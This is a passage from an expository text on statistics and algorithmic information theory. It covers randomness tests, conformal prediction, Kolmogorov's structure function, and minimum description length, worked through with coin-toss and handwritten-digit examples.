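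An ordinary file compressor can serve as the chosen test. Boris Ryabko and his colleagues developed tests that reject the hypothesis of a fair coin if a lossless compressor shortens the record by enough bits. If the compressed files are self-delimiting, a fair coin produces a record that shrinks by t bits or more with probability at most 2^-t. This bound contains no unknown constant because the compressor is fixed. Shen describes tossing a coin a million times and compressing the record with the program gzip. However often one repeats this, he writes, gzip will never save more than 1%, since fewer than one in 2^10000 records can be compressed that much. He thinks this regularity deserves to be called a law of nature. But gzip also fails to compress most output of a good pseudorandom generator, a program that might expand a seed of 1,000 bits into ten billion bits. Such output has low complexity,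 but this is practically impossible to detect without the seed.

### Conformal prediction

Tests can also produce predictions. Suppose we have n examples, each an object with its label, such as an image of a handwritten digit and the digit it represents. To label a new image, we could try each possible label in turn and calculate the randomness deficiency of all n + 1 examples together. A label that makes the deficiency large is implausible. This ideal method is not computable, but it led to a practical one, conformal prediction, which grew out of discussions between Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik in 1996.

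1. Choose a rule that scores how strange each example looks among the others. For handwritten digits, Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, divides the distance to the nearest image with the same label by the distance to the nearest image with a different label.
2. Attach a provisional label to the new image and score all n + 1 examples.
3. The p-value of the label is the fraction of the n + 1 examples, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one.
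4. Predict the set of all labels whose p-values are above a chosen level ε.

Suppose we have 99 labelled images and one new image. If we label the new image 7 and it is the third strangest of the 100, the p-value is 0.03, so we exclude 7 at the 5% level. If we label it 1 and 40 of the 100 images are at least as strange, the p-value is 0.40, so 1 stays in the set.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 - ε. With the true label attached, the new example is exchangeable with the others, so it is equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking. The chance that it is among the five strangest of 100 is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any number of examples and any distribution of the data, and requires no prior over distributions. A poor scoring rule makes the sets larger but does not invalidate the guarantee. The 95% is an average over all the data that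 might have occurred, including the training examples, not the probability that this particular set contains the label of this particular image.

Machine-learning researchers usually assume that data are IID, which is stronger than the exchangeability that conformal prediction uses. Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman (2003), in *Transductive Confidence Machine Is Universal*, proved that the stronger assumption cannot improve prediction much when there are few possible labels. As Vovk presents their theorem, an ideal conformal predictor has almost as many bits of evidence against each false label as an ideal predictor that is valid for IID data. The loss consists of a logarithmic term, a term that grows with the number of labels, and one that grows with the deficiency of the true data. The wide gap between the two assumptions therefore affects prediction only when the true data do not look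 IID. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant, so it cannot be applied directly to real predictions.

Vovk's 2025 papers replace that constant with explicit factors. For any e-value rule that is valid for IID data and ignores the order of the training examples, there is a conformal rule whose e-value against every false label is smaller by a factor of at most e × (number of labels - 1) × G. Here e ≈ 2.718, and G is an e-value calculated from the true data, so it is rarely large if the data are IID. Apart from G, the factor is about 2.7 for two labels and 24 for the ten digits. *Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) extends the comparison to numerical labels, for which the bounds hold on average. It also proves that the factor e lost in moving from IID to exchangeable data cannot be reduced in this average comparison.

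The same factor separates the smallest possible p-values. A conformal p-value is never below 1/(n + 1), because the new example is always included in the count of examples at least as strange as itself. *Inductive randomness predictors* (Vovk, 2025) shows that under the IID assumption the limit falls to about 1/(e(n + 1)). With 99 examples and a new one, the limits are 0.01 and 0.0037. Suppose that only the new example is strange. An exchangeable source could always produce exactly one strange example in 100, in a random position, so the new one would be the strange one with probability 0.01. An IID source cannot guarantee exactly one strange example. If each example is strange with probability q, the probability that only the last one is strange is q(1 - q)^99, which is never above 0.0037.

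Vovk uses this difference to improve on inductive conformal predictors, the most popular kind of conformal predictor. These train a model on one part of the data and rank the new example against the rest. For every such predictor, he constructs another that never gives a larger p-value and sometimes gives a smaller one. It is still an open question whether any of these improvements is clearly useful in practice.

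All of these guarantees assume at least exchangeable data, and real data often violate this assumption because their source changes over time. One example is the USPS collection of handwritten digits, a standard machine-learning dataset. Vovk applied a standard statistical test to the strangeness scores of its images in their original order and obtained a p-value of 2.7 × 10^-11. He also describes monitoring data as they arrive by having an imaginary gambler use the conformal p-values to bet against exchangeability. If the gambler's capital grows greatly, the data have probably stopped being exchangeable and the predictor needs retraining.

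### Why a test result is not a posterior

A test can reject a hypothesis, but it does not give the hypothesis a probability. If a record of coin tosses has a deficiency of ten bits, its e-value is 1,024 and its p-value is just under 0.001, so a test at the 0.1% level rejects the fair coin. To calculate a posterior, a Bayesian also needs a rival hypothesis and a prior. Suppose the rival makes the record 1,024 times as probable as the fair coin does, but has a prior probability of one in a million. The rival's posterior is then about one in a thousand, and the fair coin's is about 99.9%. The test limits how often we reject true hypotheses, but it ignores how plausible the alternatives were beforehand.

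Passing a test does not make a hypothesis probable either. A string of 1,000 bits with no pattern has a deficiency near zero for a fair coin. The same is true for the set that contains only that string, since log₂ 1 is zero. The deficiency alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the fair coin to the one-string set, a useless hypothesis whose description is as long as the data.

Bayesians can still use these tests to check their own assumptions. In his 2019 paper on the non-algorithmic theory, Vovk treats a Bayesian model as a single hypothesis, in which the prior produces a parameter, such as the bias of a coin, and the parameter determines the probabilities of the data. An e-value against the parameter and the data together is the product of an e-value against the parameter under the prior and an e-value against the data given the parameter. The data count against the whole model if this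 product is large for every parameter. A reasoner who puts the entire prior on a fair coin will not change the prediction after any run of heads. But a record of 1,000 heads has a deficiency of nearly 1,000 bits, which is enough reason to reject the model, including its prior.

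## Kolmogorov's structure function and the choice of a model for one string

Randomness deficiency alone gives no reason to reject the set that contains only the observed string. In talks in 1973 and 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a way to weigh a model's fit against the length of its description. The only record of this proposal in his own words is a short abstract. Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (2004). They quote the information theorist Thomas Cover, who remembered "many long hours trying to understand the motivation" of the approach.

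### One string and the sets that contain it

The data are a single string x, and a model is any finite set S of strings that contains x. We do not have to assume that a random process produced x or to assign probabilities to the models. S serves as a sample space, since it contains the strings with which we compare x, but we choose it after seeing the data.

K(S) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints every member of S and then halts. Vereshchagin and Shen explain that the program has to halt because otherwise every string would have a simple, well-fitting model. If a program could keep adding members without ever indicating that the list was complete, the set of all strings with complexity at most k would have a very short description, and it would fit any string of complexity k well.

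We can use sets instead of probability distributions with little loss. Given a computable distribution P, we can take the set of all strings that are about as probable as x or more probable. If x has n bits, describing it with this set instead of P takes on the order of log n extra bits.

Each model S gives a two-part code for x. The first part is a program of K(S) bits that computes S, and the second is the position of x in a list of S's members, which takes another log₂ |S| bits. K(x) is therefore at most K(S) + log₂ |S| plus a constant.

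Kolmogorov put a limit α on the complexity of the model and asked how small a set containing x can be within that limit. Vereshchagin and Vitányi study his function alongside two others. For each α, and over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α:

- h(α), the structure function, is the smallest value of log₂ |S|.
- λ(α), the description-length function, is the smallest value of K(S) + log₂ |S|.
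- β(α), the best-fit function, is the smallest randomness deficiency of x in S, which is log₂ |S| - K(x | S).

Finding h(α) is maximum likelihood estimation with a limit on the complexity of the model. If all members of S are equally probable, x has probability 1/|S|, so the smallest set gives x the highest probability. Without the limit, the method always selects the set that contains only x.

### A string with 100 ones

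Let x be a string of 1,000 bits that contains 100 ones and has no other pattern. For simplicity, we treat the length as known and ignore the constants that depend on the machine. There are 1,001 possible numbers of ones, so stating the number takes about ten bits. Identifying x among the strings with exactly 100 ones takes another 464 bits. K(x) is therefore about 474 bits. The table compares five models.

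| Model S | K(S) | log₂ \|S\| | Total | Total minus K(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 526 |
| Strings with at most 128 ones | 4 | 547 | 551 | 77 |
| Strings with exactly 100 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 | 0 |
| One of 2^200 equal parts of the 100-ones set | 210 | 264 | 474 | 0 |
| Only x | 474 | 0 | 474 | 0 |

Stating the limit of 128 takes only four bits because it is one of the ten powers of two below 1,000. The fourth model comes from listing all strings with 100 ones in alphabetical order, cutting the list into 2^200 equal parts and keeping the part that contains x. Specifying the part takes 200 bits, but specifying the position of x within it takes 200 bits fewer than in the full list.

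No two-part code can be shorter than K(x), so the graph of h never falls below the line α + h(α) = K(x). The graph lies far above this line at very low values of α, where the models underfit because they don't capture the shortage of ones. It meets the line at about α = 10, where the model is the set of strings with exactly 100 ones.

Beyond that point, h falls by one bit for every bit added to α, and the total stays at 474. Models further along the line overfit, because their extra bits record accidental features of x, such as its place in the alphabetical list. The last model contains only x.

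Vereshchagin and Vitányi call a model on the line a sufficient statistic, after Ronald Fisher's term for a summary that keeps all the relevant information in a sample. The simplest such model is the minimal sufficient statistic. In this example it divides the 474 bits of x into ten bits of structure and 464 bits of noise.

All the sufficient statistics have the same total length, and x is typical of each, so neither criterion distinguishes between them. One reason to prefer the simplest and largest set, given by Vereshchagin and Shen, is that we can always cut it into smaller sets on the line, but we cannot always obtain a larger set on the line from a smaller one.

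The general theorems about these functions have errors of order log n. For 1,000 bits, log₂ n is about ten, as large as the description of the best model in the table. The theorems are therefore precise enough to show that a very simple model saves about 526 bits, but not that describing the model takes ten bits rather than thirty. The saving grows much faster than the error as the string gets longer. For a million bits with 100,000 ones, stating the number of ones takes 20 bits and saves about 531,000.

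### Why the shortest two-part code gives the best fit

In the table, the last column is also approximately the randomness deficiency of x in each set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the corresponding minimum values agree for every string:

β(α) = h(α) + α - K(x) = λ(α) - K(x),

up to errors of the order of log n, both in the values and in α. K(x) is the same for every model. Among all models within the limit, the one with the shortest two-part code therefore also has the smallest deficiency, to within the error.

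For any set A containing x, let the excess be K(A) + log₂ |A| - K(x), the number of bits by which the two-part code is longer than the shortest description of x. The proof compares the excess with the deficiency, ignoring logarithmic terms.

1. The excess minus the deficiency is K(A) + K(x | A) - K(x). By symmetry of information, this equals K(A | x), the number of bits needed to describe the model to someone who has the data. It cannot be negative, so the deficiency is never larger than the excess. A short two-part code guarantees a good fit.
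2. A good fit does not guarantee a short two-part code. Suppose x is a random string of 1,000 bits, and A contains every 1,000-bit string except y, which is random and unrelated to x. Then x is typical of A, but any description of A has to identify y, so the excess is about 1,000 bits.
3. Suppose A has complexity i, contains 2^j strings and has K(A | x) = k. Given x, an algorithm can list all sets of this size and complexity that contain x. If the list had far fewer than 2^k sets, the position of A on it would describe A in fewer than k bits. So x belongs to about 2^k such sets. In the example above, we could have left out almost any other string instead of y.
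4. There are at most about 2^i sets with complexity i, and each contains 2^j strings. At most 2^(i+j-k) strings can therefore belong to 2^k or more of them. An algorithm can collect these strings, including x, into about 2^(i-k) new sets of 2^j strings each. Stating which new set contains x takes only i - k bits.

The new set is the same size as A, but its description is k bits shorter, so its excess is no larger than A's deficiency. Applying this to the best-fitting set within the limit gives a set whose two-part code is as short as the theorem requires.

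Step 4 is difficult because the algorithm has to complete its new sets before some of the strings qualify. Vereshchagin and Shen solve this by also collecting strings that have already appeared in half the required number of sets. This at most doubles the number of strings, and the algorithm then needs a new batch only after another 2^k/2 of the original sets have appeared.

An ordinary statistical guarantee is that a method will probably select a good model, with the probability taken over all the data that might have occurred. The theorem applies to the string actually observed and has no exceptions, so Vereshchagin and Vitányi write that the selection succeeds with certainty. It also does not require the true source to be among the models. In their example, a fair coin produces 100,000 zeros in a row. The fair coin is the true source, but a method that gave it as the explanation of these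 data would be a bad one. If no model within the limit fits well, the shortest two-part code still identifies one that fits about as well as any of them can. The certainty depends on defining fit as typicality.

The second part of the code has to be the full log₂ |S| bits, even when x has a shorter description within S. Consider 1,000 zeros and two models, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on zero. If we compressed the second part as far as possible, it would take only a few bits under either model, since "print zeros" is a short instruction, and we would have no reason to prefer one model to the other. At its full length, the second part takes 1,000 bits under the fair coin and none under the other coin.

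A Bayesian could make the same choice by giving each set S a prior weight of 2^-K(S), treating its members as equally probable and picking the set with the highest posterior. The theorem justifies the choice without assuming that simple models are more likely to be true. Short model descriptions matter here because they help to find a set of which x is typical.

The structure function can also be interpreted in terms of prediction. Suppose a predictor gives a probability for each bit before seeing it and loses -log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurs. Any finite set of strings can serve as a predictor. The probability it gives to a one is the fraction of the members matching the bits so far that continue with a one. For the set of 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones, this is 0.1 at the start. If 60 ones have appeared in the first 500 bits, it is 40/500, or 0.08. The total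 loss on x is 464 bits, compared with 1,000 for a predictor that always gives 0.5. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the smallest total loss of any predictor with complexity at most α is h(α), up to logarithmic terms. Choosing this predictor requires the whole string, so h(α) measures how well someone could have predicted x, but the result doesn't show how to predict unseen bits.

### Strings with no simple model

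The string with 100 ones is complex, but a very simple model fits it. Kolmogorov asked whether every complex string has such a model. In his abstract, he calls a string random only in a negative sense if it has no short description. For the string to be "probabilistically random" in a positive sense, its structure function must also reach the diagonal at a relatively small α. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) restates this condition as a small excess at a low model complexity. After the abstract, Kolmogorov called a string (α, β)-stochastic if its deficiency is at most β in some set of complexity at most α.

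Every structure function falls by at least one bit for each bit added to α, because we can always cut a set into parts. It starts at about n or below and reaches zero at about K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that for any curve that meets these conditions, there is a string whose structure function follows it to within a logarithmic error plus the number of bits needed to describe the curve. Leonid Levin had earlier proved a less precise version in answer to a question from Kolmogorov.

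In the most extreme case, a million-bit string has a complexity of 500,000, but h(α) stays close to 1,000,000 - α until α reaches about 500,000, then drops to zero. Every model with a description much shorter than 500,000 bits has a deficiency of about 500,000 bits. In effect, the only explanations are the set of all million-bit strings, or parts of it, and the string itself. Vereshchagin and Shen call such strings antistochastic. If we erase any 500,000 of the bits, a program can restore them from the rest with only a logarithmic amount of extra information.

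To define such a string, we eliminate every string that belongs to a set with a two-part code of less than n bits, where n is a million. Such a set A has fewer than 2^(n-K(A)) members, and by Kraft's inequality the weights 2^-K(A) add up to at most 1. Together, the sets therefore contain fewer than 2^n strings, so at least one n-bit string belongs to none of them. If we use only the sets with complexity below 500,000 bits, the alphabetically first n-bit string left over has a description of about 500,000 bits. To find it, we need to know which programs shorter than 500,000 bits eventually halt. We can work this out from the one that runs the longest before halting, since any of these programs still running when it stops will run forever.

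Coin tosses and other random processes almost never produce strings like this. A string drawn from a distribution P rarely has a large deficiency under P, so if P has a short description, it is almost certainly a good, simple model for the string. Vereshchagin and Shen extend this to every randomized algorithm, including those that may run forever. For an algorithm with a short description, the probability of producing an n-bit string with no good model of complexity α or less is at most 2^-α times a power of n.

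### Why ordinary data have flat structure functions

Antistochastic strings contain a great deal of information about which programs halt. The halting sequence is the infinite string whose i-th bit is 1 if the i-th program halts and 0 if it does not. No algorithm can compute it. The information it contains about x is K(x) minus the complexity of x for a machine that can consult the sequence.

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that strings which share little information with the halting sequence all have flat structure functions. Here "flat" describes the excess h(α) + α - K(x), which falls to about zero at a low α and stays there. The structure function itself is not horizontal, since it goes on falling by one bit for each bit of α. Epstein's bound, which he takes from a 2001 paper by Péter Gács, John Tromp and Vitányi, is that h reaches the diagonal when α is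 no larger than

K(K(x)) + the information shared by x and the halting sequence,

up to logarithmic terms. K(K(x)) is the number of bits needed to state the number K(x), which is only a few dozen for a million-bit string.

The model that achieves this is easy to construct. Let k be the complexity of x, and let a program list all strings with complexity at most k in the order it finds them. We write the length N of the list as a sum of powers of two, as in 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, and cut the list into blocks of these sizes, starting with the largest. The model is the block that contains x. If x is in one of the large early blocks, describing the block takes only k and the first few binary digits of N. If x is in a small block near the end, we can run the program until x appears, at which point we know that few strings remain. That gives us most of the digits of N, and with them much information about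 which programs halt. So a string that contains little information about which programs halt must be in a large block.

The block fits x perfectly, and its two-part code is about as short as possible. But it depends only on the complexity of x and a few digits of N, so a photograph, a novel and a record of coin tosses could all have the same block. Even for the string with 100 ones, the block is about as good by this measure as the set a statistician would choose, because both have short descriptions and their total lengths agree to within the logarithmic error.

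Vereshchagin and Shen write that "this looks like a failure" and give the example of a digitized old, scratched recording. One would hope that its minimal sufficient statistic would contain the original sound and the general character of the noise. Suppose the sound takes 300,000 bits to describe and the noise another 500,000. The natural model then has a complexity of 300,000 bits and gives a total of about 800,000. The block of low-complexity strings gives the same total, but the block itself takes only a few dozen bits to describe. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore no more complex than the block, and it does not contain the sound. Vereshchagin and Vitányi had interpreted the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic as the amount of meaningful information in the data, which would be close to zero for this recording.

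This applies to all real data if none of them contain much information about the halting sequence. Levin thought none did, and gave this as his reason for never publishing his theorem about the shapes. Epstein relies on Levin's Independence Postulate: if a mathematical statement of n bits defines one sequence, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate another in the physical world, the two share at most about n + k bits of information. The halting sequence has a short definition, so data that are easy to locate can't contain much information about it.

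This is a postulate about the physical world, so nobody can prove it mathematically. But for data from computable processes, Epstein can cite two theorems. Applying a program to a string increases the string's information about the halting sequence by at most about the length of the program. Random sampling adds more than m bits with probability at most about 2^-m. Vereshchagin and Vitányi suggest that small samples from complex processes will typically have no simple model. By these theorems, this could happen regularly only if the process itself contained a great deal of halting information. However, a string that contains a great deal of halting information can still have a simple model. Among programs of at most n bits, the one that runs longest before halting contains about n bits of halting information, but it is also nearly random, so its structure function is flat.

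### Restricting the models

Epstein concludes that the unrestricted structure function cannot separate good models of real data from bad ones. He compares it to a theory that no observation could contradict, because the class of all finite sets contains a simple, perfect model for every string we are likely to meet. Markov chains, which predict each bit from a fixed number of previous bits, can fail by contrast. For example, some simple programs print sequences in which every block of bits occurs as often as it would in coin tosses. A Markov chain captures none of their structure, so its two-part code stays far longer than K(x). Epstein proposes substantially limiting the models and their codes, as statisticians do when they use minimum description length.

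One such limit is to admit only strong models, a term from Vereshchagin and Shen. A set is a strong model for x if a short program that halts on every input computes the set from x. If x has a structured beginning followed by random bits, the set of all strings of the same length with that beginning is a strong model. For some strings, blocks from the list of low-complexity strings are not strong models. *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) uses sets generated by symmetries. An example is the set of strings of a given length with exactly 100 ones, since we can turn any of them into any other by reordering its bits. If a search finds no good model of this kind, the string has little symmetry, but it may have other patterns. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) replaces K(S) in the structure function with a computable measure of complexity.

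Another option is to fix a family of sets in advance. Vereshchagin and Shen study Hamming balls, each of which contains all strings that differ from a central string in at most r places. Hamming balls suit messages that have passed through a noisy channel. The link between short two-part codes and good fit still holds for this family, up to logarithmic terms, and every shape of the curve still occurs, though with a larger error of about √(n log n).

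Epstein objects that the proof about shapes again constructs its strings from halting information, so they may not exist in nature. He leaves open whether many strings could share a given shape, which would avoid the problem. Another of Vereshchagin and Shen's examples shows that many strings do share one particular shape. They describe a simple set E whose members are spread so thinly that no Hamming ball of a certain radius contains more than n of them. Let x be a random member of E. Any ball of that radius around x has a complexity of almost K(x), because x can be identified by naming the ball and then picking x from the at most n members of E in it. So E is a perfect simple model for x, but no simple ball fits x well. Since x is a random choice from a simple set, it almost certainly contains little halting information.

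Ordinary data can therefore fit Hamming balls poorly, and a good fit is informative. But someone has to choose the model family before the analysis. Vereshchagin and Shen describe this choice as a priori information about the source of the data, which Kolmogorov's original proposal did not require.

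## Minimum description length as a computable version

Epstein's advice to restrict the models matches what statisticians have done since 1978, when the Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length (MDL). Kolmogorov's 1965 paper inspired Rissanen, but he replaced the set of all computer programs with a family of codes that the statistician chooses in advance. The preferred model gives the shortest total description of the data within that family.

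No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), and its value depends heavily on the choice of machine when samples are small. Minimum description length avoids both problems by restricting the codes used to describe the data. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) recommends a family of codes narrow enough that we can always compute the shortest description, and wide enough to compress many kinds of regular data. Some regular data will remain uncompressed. Codes for biased coins, for example, can exploit a surplus of heads but not the pattern in the digits of π. The code lengths are exact, with no unknown constant, even for 100 tosses.

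### Paying for the choice of coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. A code for a fair coin uses one bit per toss, or 100 bits. A coin with bias p gives this record the probability p^70 × (1 - p)^30, which is highest at p = 0.7. The corresponding code length is 88.1 bits. (MDL compares lengths without rounding them to whole bits.)

The saving of 11.9 bits is overstated because we picked p = 0.7 after seeing the record. Grünwald imagines a sender and a receiver who must agree on a code before the tosses. The receiver cannot decode the 88.1-bit message without knowing which value of p the sender used.

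A two-part code solves this by naming the coin first. Grünwald's example has nine coins, with biases of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Naming one of them takes log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits, which brings the total to 91.3 bits. Allowing all 101 possible frequencies of heads would lengthen the name to 6.7 bits and the total to 94.8. The finer grid wastes bits, since 100 tosses can hardly distinguish a bias of 0.70 from one of 0.71. For n tosses, a spacing of about 1/√n is enough.

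Someone still has to choose the grid and the names. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this a main problem with two-part codes, because a hypothesis can have a short name in one code and a very long one in another.

Two-part codes also waste code words, because each of the nine coins provides one for the same record and the sender needs only the shortest. Averaging the probabilities that the nine coins give to the record, instead of picking the best coin, reduces the total from 91.3 to 91.1 bits. This average is a Bayesian mixture with a prior of 1/9 on each coin.

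With a uniform prior over p, the mixture gives the record a length of 91.3 bits. This is the sum of log₂ 101 = 6.7 bits for the number of heads and 84.6 bits for the record's position among all sequences with that number of heads. So the Bayesian mixture gives exactly the same length as a two-part code that uses finite sets, as in Kolmogorov's structure function.

### Predicting one toss at a time

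A predictive code uses the earlier tosses to calculate a probability of heads before each new toss, without specifying a coin. The code length of the record is the total loss, where the loss on each toss is again -log₂ of the probability we gave to the outcome. Rissanen and the statistician A. P. Dawid developed this idea independently in 1984, and Dawid called it "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential".

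Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule predicts the next toss from the frequency of heads so far, after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. This makes the probability of heads (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). Without the imaginary tosses, tails would have a probability of zero after two heads, so a tail on the third toss would need an infinitely long code word. For the sequence HHT, the rule gives the actual outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, whose product is 1/12. HTH also gets 1/12, because only the numbers of heads and tails matter.

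For the record with 70 heads, Laplace's rule gives 91.3 bits again, because it makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian with a uniform prior. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) point out that such exact matches are special to coins and dice. For other models, a predictive code based on a reasonable estimator usually behaves much like a Bayesian mixture without being identical to one.

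Choosing the model with the shortest predictive code means choosing the one that best predicted unseen outcomes. This resembles cross-validation, in which statisticians fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. But a predictive code predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later data to predict earlier data.

### Regret and normalized maximum likelihood

All of these codes need more than 88.1 bits. The regret of a code on a record x is the number of extra bits it needs compared with the best-fitting member of the model class. Let P̂(x) be the highest probability that any distribution in the class gives to x. For a code based on a distribution Q, the regret is

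-log₂ Q(x) + log₂ P̂(x).

Since nobody knows in advance which record will occur, Rissanen looked for the code with the smallest regret in the worst case. Yuri Shtarkov had found it in 1987. His distribution, normalized maximum likelihood (NML), is

P_NML(x) = P̂(x) / Σ P̂(y),

where the sum runs over every possible record y of the same length.

The division is necessary because the values of P̂ add up to more than one. For 100 tosses they add up to about 13.2, so no prefix code could give every record the length that its own best coin would give it. After the division, the NML code for a record is longer than the best coin's code by

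COMP = log₂ Σ P̂(y),

which is the complexity of the model class. For 100 tosses, COMP is log₂ 13.2, or 3.7 bits. The record with 70 heads therefore takes 88.1 + 3.7 bits, or 91.9 before rounding the two parts.

NML has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Its regret is COMP for every record, so its worst case is also COMP. Any other distribution must give at least one record a lower probability than NML does, because NML's probabilities add up to one and the other distribution's cannot add up to more. On that record, the other distribution's regret is greater than COMP.

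COMP can also be interpreted as the logarithm of the number of distributions in a class that the data can distinguish. For a class of M distributions, Σ P̂(y) equals M minus the sum, over all members, of the probability that data from that member fit another member better. These probabilities shrink as independent data accumulate, so COMP approaches log₂ M. The class of biased coins has infinitely many members, but 100 tosses can distinguish only about 13 of them.

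For 70 heads in 100 tosses, the code length is 100 bits with the fair coin and 91.9 bits with the class of all coins, so we choose the class. For 50 heads, the class would need 103.7 bits, and we would choose the fair coin. The class has the shorter code only if there are at least 62 heads or at least 62 tails. The ratio of the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) probability to the fair coin's probability is also a valid e-value, since NML probabilities add up to one. For 70 heads, this ratio is about 280.

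COMP can differ greatly between models with the same number of parameters. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compares two-parameter versions of two theories of how people value gambles. Expected utility theory applies a curved scale to the person's final wealth, while dual theory distorts the probabilities. The two parameters of expected utility theory bend its curve in similar ways, whereas those of dual theory separately control the curvature and height of the probability curve, which lets it fit many more patterns. For 50 gambles, COMP is 2.7 bits for expected utility theory and 7.4 bits for dual theory.

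Cueva simulated 10,000 datasets from each theory. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalize only the number of parameters, chose it in 48% of cases, no better than chance. Cross-validation chose it in 68% and MDL in 99%. When dual theory had generated the data, all four methods chose it at least 99% of the time. One of the two theories was true in every simulation, which made the task easier than choosing between two false theories.

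### How Jeffreys' prior links NML to Bayes

For 70 heads, NML needs about 0.6 bits more than the uniform mixture. The table below gives the length for the best-fitting coin and the number of bits each method adds to it.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Best-fitting coin | NML | Jeffreys mixture | Uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100.0 | +3.72 | +3.65 | +3.01 |
| 70 | 88.1 | +3.72 | +3.65 | +3.13 |
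| 100 | 0 | +3.72 | +4.15 | +6.66 |

Only coins with a bias near the observed frequency give the record a high probability. The mixture's probability is therefore roughly the best coin's probability multiplied by the share of the prior in this range. The width of the range is proportional to √(p(1 - p)/n), so doubling the number of tosses adds half a bit to the uniform mixture's regret. COMP grows at the same rate. As long as the frequency of heads stays away from 0 and 1, the two code lengths differ by at most a constant, while the total length usually grows in proportion to n.

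The range is narrower near p = 0 and p = 1, so a uniform prior puts less weight in it there. The uniform mixture therefore does slightly better than NML on balanced records and much worse on a run of 100 heads. In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that compensates for this. For a coin, its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 - p)), so it gives more weight to extreme biases. With this prior, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1/2) / (tosses + 1).

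For a model with k parameters θ, the regret of NML and that of the mixture with Jeffreys' prior both approach

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

as n grows. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values of θ, and |I(θ)| is its determinant. For a coin, the integral is π and the formula gives 3.65 bits for 100 tosses. Grünwald lists conditions for the result, one of which is that the best-fitting parameters stay away from the edge of their range. A record of all heads violates it, and in that case a gap of about half a bit remains however long the record is.

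Jeffreys intended his prior for people with no useful knowledge about the parameters. Rissanen's approach, which aims to keep the worst-case regret small, leads to nearly the same distribution. Both avoid a weakness of the principle of indifference. Making the prior uniform over p² instead of p changes the length of our record from 91.3 to 90.8 bits. The NML length stays at 91.9 because it depends on which distributions are in the class, not on how we label them.

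With little data, these differences can affect conclusions. For 61 heads in 100 tosses, the uniform mixture takes 99.5 bits, the fair coin 100 and NML 100.2, so the uniform mixture favours a biased coin but NML does not. After three heads in a row, Jeffreys' prior gives a fourth head a probability of 0.875, compared with 0.8 for the uniform prior.

### Descriptions without belief or truth

Rissanen saw a model as a language for describing regular features of data, and held that one language can be more useful than another without being true. In a 1989 passage that Grünwald quotes, he rejects "the false assumption that the observed data actually were generated by a distribution". In *Basics of estimation*, Rissanen (2010) repeats that estimation should not aim to recover a "true" distribution. On this view, the 91.9 bits measure how well the class of biased coins describes one record, not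 anyone's degree of belief that the coin is biased. Because MDL need not assume that chance produced the data, it does without a prior in sense (c).

Rissanen also redefines noise, which statisticians usually think of as random variation in the source of the data. For him it is the part of the data that the current model cannot compress, so some of it may count as structure under another model.

MDL avoids a problem that Bayesians face when they know their models are wrong. Engineers have successfully used simple statistical models of speech, although nobody thinks speech follows them exactly. Grünwald points out that a strict Bayesian who puts a prior on these models assigns a total probability of one to a set of hypotheses they believe to be false. In MDL, the same prior is only a tool for building a short code. Grünwald acknowledges that some versions of Bayesianism, including de Finetti's,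 also avoid the problem.

Critics have objected that MDL assumes the world is simple. Grünwald replies that choosing simple models for small samples is a strategy, not a claim about the world. Suppose we fit polynomials to noisy data from the curve y = eˣ, which no polynomial matches exactly. With a few points, a low-degree polynomial usually predicts better than one that passes through every point. As more data arrive, MDL selects higher-degree polynomials that come ever closer to the curve. The example shows that preferring simple models can work in a complex world, but not that it always works when the models are wrong, as a later section explains.

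### Wallace's minimum message length

Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed a similar method in 1968, ten years before Rissanen and without knowing about Kolmogorov complexity. Their minimum message length (MML) method also selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest description, but the statistician first states a subjective prior over models and parameters, then designs a two-part code with the shortest average length under that prior. Rissanen's NML code instead minimizes the worst-case regret, which requires no average over hypotheses.

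Wallace and his colleagues describe MML as fully Bayesian. They use a short code to choose one hypothesis when a full posterior would be hard to use. Grünwald's example is the evolutionary tree of a group of species. The posterior may be spread over many very different trees, and a biologist can't learn much from their average. Picking the parameters with the highest posterior density doesn't work in general, because the result can change when we parameterize the same model differently. MML avoids this by choosing how precisely to state each parameter.

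Minimum message length (MML) and minimum description length (MDL) often give similar results in practice, so similar code lengths do not show which philosophy is right. A follower of Wallace can treat the length of the first part of the message, which states the hypothesis, as a prior belief measured in bits, but a follower of Rissanen can use the same code without holding that belief.

### Choosing the model class by hand

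MDL can only find regularities that its model class can express. Suppose 100 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. There are 50 heads, so the NML code for biased coins takes 103.7 bits, more than the 100 bits needed to write out the tosses directly. A predictive code for Markov chains in which each toss depends only on the previous one, using Jeffreys' rule separately after heads and after tails, takes about 8 bits. The statistician can use the data to compare how well these classes compress, but has to think of the classes first.

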